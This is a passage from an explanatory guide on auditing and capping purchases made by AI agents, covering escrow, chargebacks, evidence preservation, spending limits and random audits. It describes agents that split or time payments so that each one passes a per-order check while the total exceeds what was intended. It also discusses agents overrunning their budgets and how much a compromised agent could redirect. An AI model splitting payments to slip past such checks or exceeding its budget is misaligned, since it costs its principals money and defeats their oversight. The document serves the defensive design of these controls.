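| 26% | $26 | $130 | $44 |
| 7% | $7 | $33 | $56 |

At 26%, the laboratory should pay now and investigate later if it can recover most of the money, but hold the payment if it can't. At 7%, holding the payment costs more than it saves, whether or not the laboratory can recover most of the money.

Basic x402 payments are irreversible. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, point out that nobody can reverse one after it executes, so any refund is a separate payment that the seller has to agree to make. They propose putting the money in escrow, where a program holds it until the seller has delivered:

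1. The buyer's agent authorises the payment, and the money moves into escrow with an expiry time.
2. If the seller's system reports delivery before a deadline, the operator that runs the protocol releases the money to the seller.
3. If the order falls through, the operator returns the money to the buyer. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim it after the expiry time.
4. After the seller has received the money, the operator can still send back all or part of it during a refund period.

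Escrow would give the laboratory time to review a flagged order. But only the operator can cancel the payment before it expires, so the auditor would have to persuade the operator in time. The buyer also has to trust the operator not to release the money without a delivery. Mohammadkhani and colleagues work for XDC AI, the operator in their reference version, and have not yet measured the system in use.

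Card payments are easier to reverse, but the rules may not favour a customer whose agent made the mistake. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, finds that Visa's public rules have expressly covered agents' purchases since April 2026, while Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention them. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, a blog post by Chargeflow, which sells help with disputes, reports that Visa's October 2026 rules hold the cardholder responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider and set no separate procedure for disputing them. American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Until the laboratory knows which rules apply to its card, it should assume that money spent by its own agent will be hard to recover.

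### What to save before changing anything

The auditor should copy the evidence before suspending or repairing the agent, because a restart may erase its memory and an update may replace the version that made the purchase. The auditor should first copy evidence that other people control, such as the seller's web page and the trace held by the agent's provider. The auditor also needs the original request, the versions of the model and its instructions, the permission in force at the time, the seller's order and the payment receipt.

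Some of these records are kept only briefly. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a vendor's newsletter, says Visa's rules require companies to retain order confirmations for 120 days. It also finds no field for a mandate's contents in the card networks' public guides to dispute files. The laboratory may therefore have to attach the mandate and explain it.

The reviewer should record each decision and the reason for it, including for false alarms. The auditor can use these records to check whether the system's probabilities are right. If the system gave 100 orders a probability of about 26%, roughly 26 of them should turn out to be misuse.

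### Limits that cap the loss in advance

A detector prevents a loss only if it flags the purchase and somebody acts in time. A spending limit caps losses even when the detector misses purchases or nobody acts on its flags. If the laboratory's agent can spend at most $5,000 a month, the laboratory can lose at most that much a month through the agent's purchases.

The agent could still lose the whole $5,000 in one morning by placing ten orders of $500. A daily limit of $600 would cap the loss over a three-day weekend at $1,800. The laboratory can set the daily limit by dividing the loss it can tolerate by the number of days that might pass before someone notices.

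Zhang and colleagues argue that approving payments one at a time does not control spending over time. One agent, or several working together, can repeat, split or carefully time payments so that each satisfies the rules but the sequence exceeds what the principal intended. The principal can withdraw the permission, but usually does so only after noticing the damage. This is a good argument against relying on a $500 limit per order, but it does not apply to every automatic check, since their own survey includes rules that limit total spending, and AP2 mandates can also contain a total budget.

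A limit on total spending has to count payments still in progress. Suppose $500 of a budget remains and the agent submits two $450 orders at the same moment. If the system checks both before subtracting either, both pass. *AESP* (2026) describes a payment protocol that avoids this by checking the daily, weekly and monthly totals and reserving the money in a single step. No other request can be processed between the check and the reservation, so the second order fails.

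Limits also block useful purchases. In an experiment described in *APEX* (2026), a spending policy for agents that buy online services cut total spending by 27.3%, or about $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded. The policy blocked requests that would have exceeded the budget, whether or not they were misuse, so some of the $150 may have been worth spending.

A spending limit works only if the software enforces it. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which AI agents overran their budgets, though the budgets covered language model use rather than purchases. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports an enforcement fault in its own system for capping an agent's spending, discovered after the results about that system had been proved. Everything an operator could inspect looked correct, and the fault was found by asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement code. A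 simple test for the laboratory is to submit a $501 order to a dummy payment service and check that the system refuses it.

### How much can go to the wrong recipients?

The kind of limit matters as well as its size. In the earlier example from Zheng and colleagues, a company may change the recipient of one payment out of four, worth 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, and it redirects the 12. A compromised agent could still misdirect 16 units.

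Suppose the company had instead limited the total amount that could go to alternative recipients. The limit would have to be at least 12 units, or the company couldn't redirect its largest payment. The agent could then send the 12 units to the old recipient and redirect all three 4-unit payments, and the company would lose all 24 units. Allowing only one successful redirected payment limits the loss to 16 units.

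No other limit could do better without blocking a plan the company had approved. Redirecting only one 4-unit payment is an approved plan. If the payment service can't determine which plan the company finally chose, it has to accept that one too, and 16 units are then wrong. In general, if the company allows *q* changes and a change of recipient leaves the amount the same, the worst loss is the sum of the 2*q* largest payments, because the agent can skip *q* changes the company wanted and make *q* others it didn't.

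The result depends on several assumptions. The company must have approved every plan with up to *q* changes, and the payments must fall due before the service can verify the latest decision. The agent can't forge signatures or alter the count, and every payment route must use the same count. If all the payments can wait for verification, the worst-case loss is zero, so waiting is better than either limit.

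Zheng and colleagues compared the two limits on batches of 16 to 64 payments in which the company could change a quarter of the recipients. Limiting the number of changes reduced the worst possible loss by 16% to 17% with simulated bank amounts and by 10% to 13% with amounts from test scenarios. In 760 of the original test scenarios, with one change allowed in each, it reduced the loss by only 2.7%. It does not reduce the loss if all the payments are equal or if the company may change at least half of them. In a local test with MetaMask's payment software, both limits allowed all 37 legitimate plans, and limiting the number of changes reduced the worst possible loss by 14%.

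These percentages describe the worst a compromised agent could do, before any refunds, not how often a compromise happens. An ordinary limit on the number of changes gives the same protection if the company sets it correctly. The result is more useful to a company that pays invoices in batches than to the laboratory, whose agent usually places one order at a time.

### Random audits of unflagged purchases

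To estimate how much misuse the detector missed, the auditor has to review a random sample of the purchases it did not flag.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 purchases and finds no misuse. If the rate of misuse were *r*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives *r* = 0.99%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For a sample of *n* purchases without misuse, this upper bound is approximately 3 / *n*.

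Even if less than 1% of unflagged orders are misused, the detector may be missing a large share of the misuse. In the earlier invented example, it flagged 80 of 100 misused orders and left 9,425 orders unflagged. One percent of those is about 94 orders, so finding no misuse in a sample of 300 would show only that the detector's recall was at least about 46%. Its recall was actually 80%, and the sample would have about a 53% chance of containing none of the 20 misused orders it missed.

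The limit of 1% is also an average over all the unflagged orders. If the 300 came equally from 20 agents, each agent contributed 15, and a clean sample of 15 only puts that agent's misuse rate below about 18%. A sample can also easily miss rare but expensive misuse. If ten of the 9,425 orders were $500 frauds, there would be about a 73% chance that the sample included none of them. The auditor can reduce this risk by sampling a larger share of expensive orders and weighting the results to correct for it. For example, if the auditor checks one in ten large orders and one in a hundred small ones, each case of misuse found counts as ten if the order is large and a hundred if it is small.

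At $25 a review, 300 checks cost $7,500, which is too much for a laboratory that spends $5,000 a month. Twenty laboratories using the same agent could share the work for $375 each. Smaller random audits also discourage people from staying just below the review threshold. If a technician places 20 small orders with his own company and the auditor checks 3% of unflagged orders at random, there is about a 46% chance that the auditor will check at least one of them.

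Reviewing a sample reveals only misuse that the reviewer can recognise. A private purchase of dry ice, backed by a false story, would pass if its records looked the same as those for a genuine urgent order. A clean result may also stop being valid when the provider updates the agent. A sample drawn from the log can't include purchases that the log omits, so the auditor should draw some of the sample from bank statements and delivery notes.
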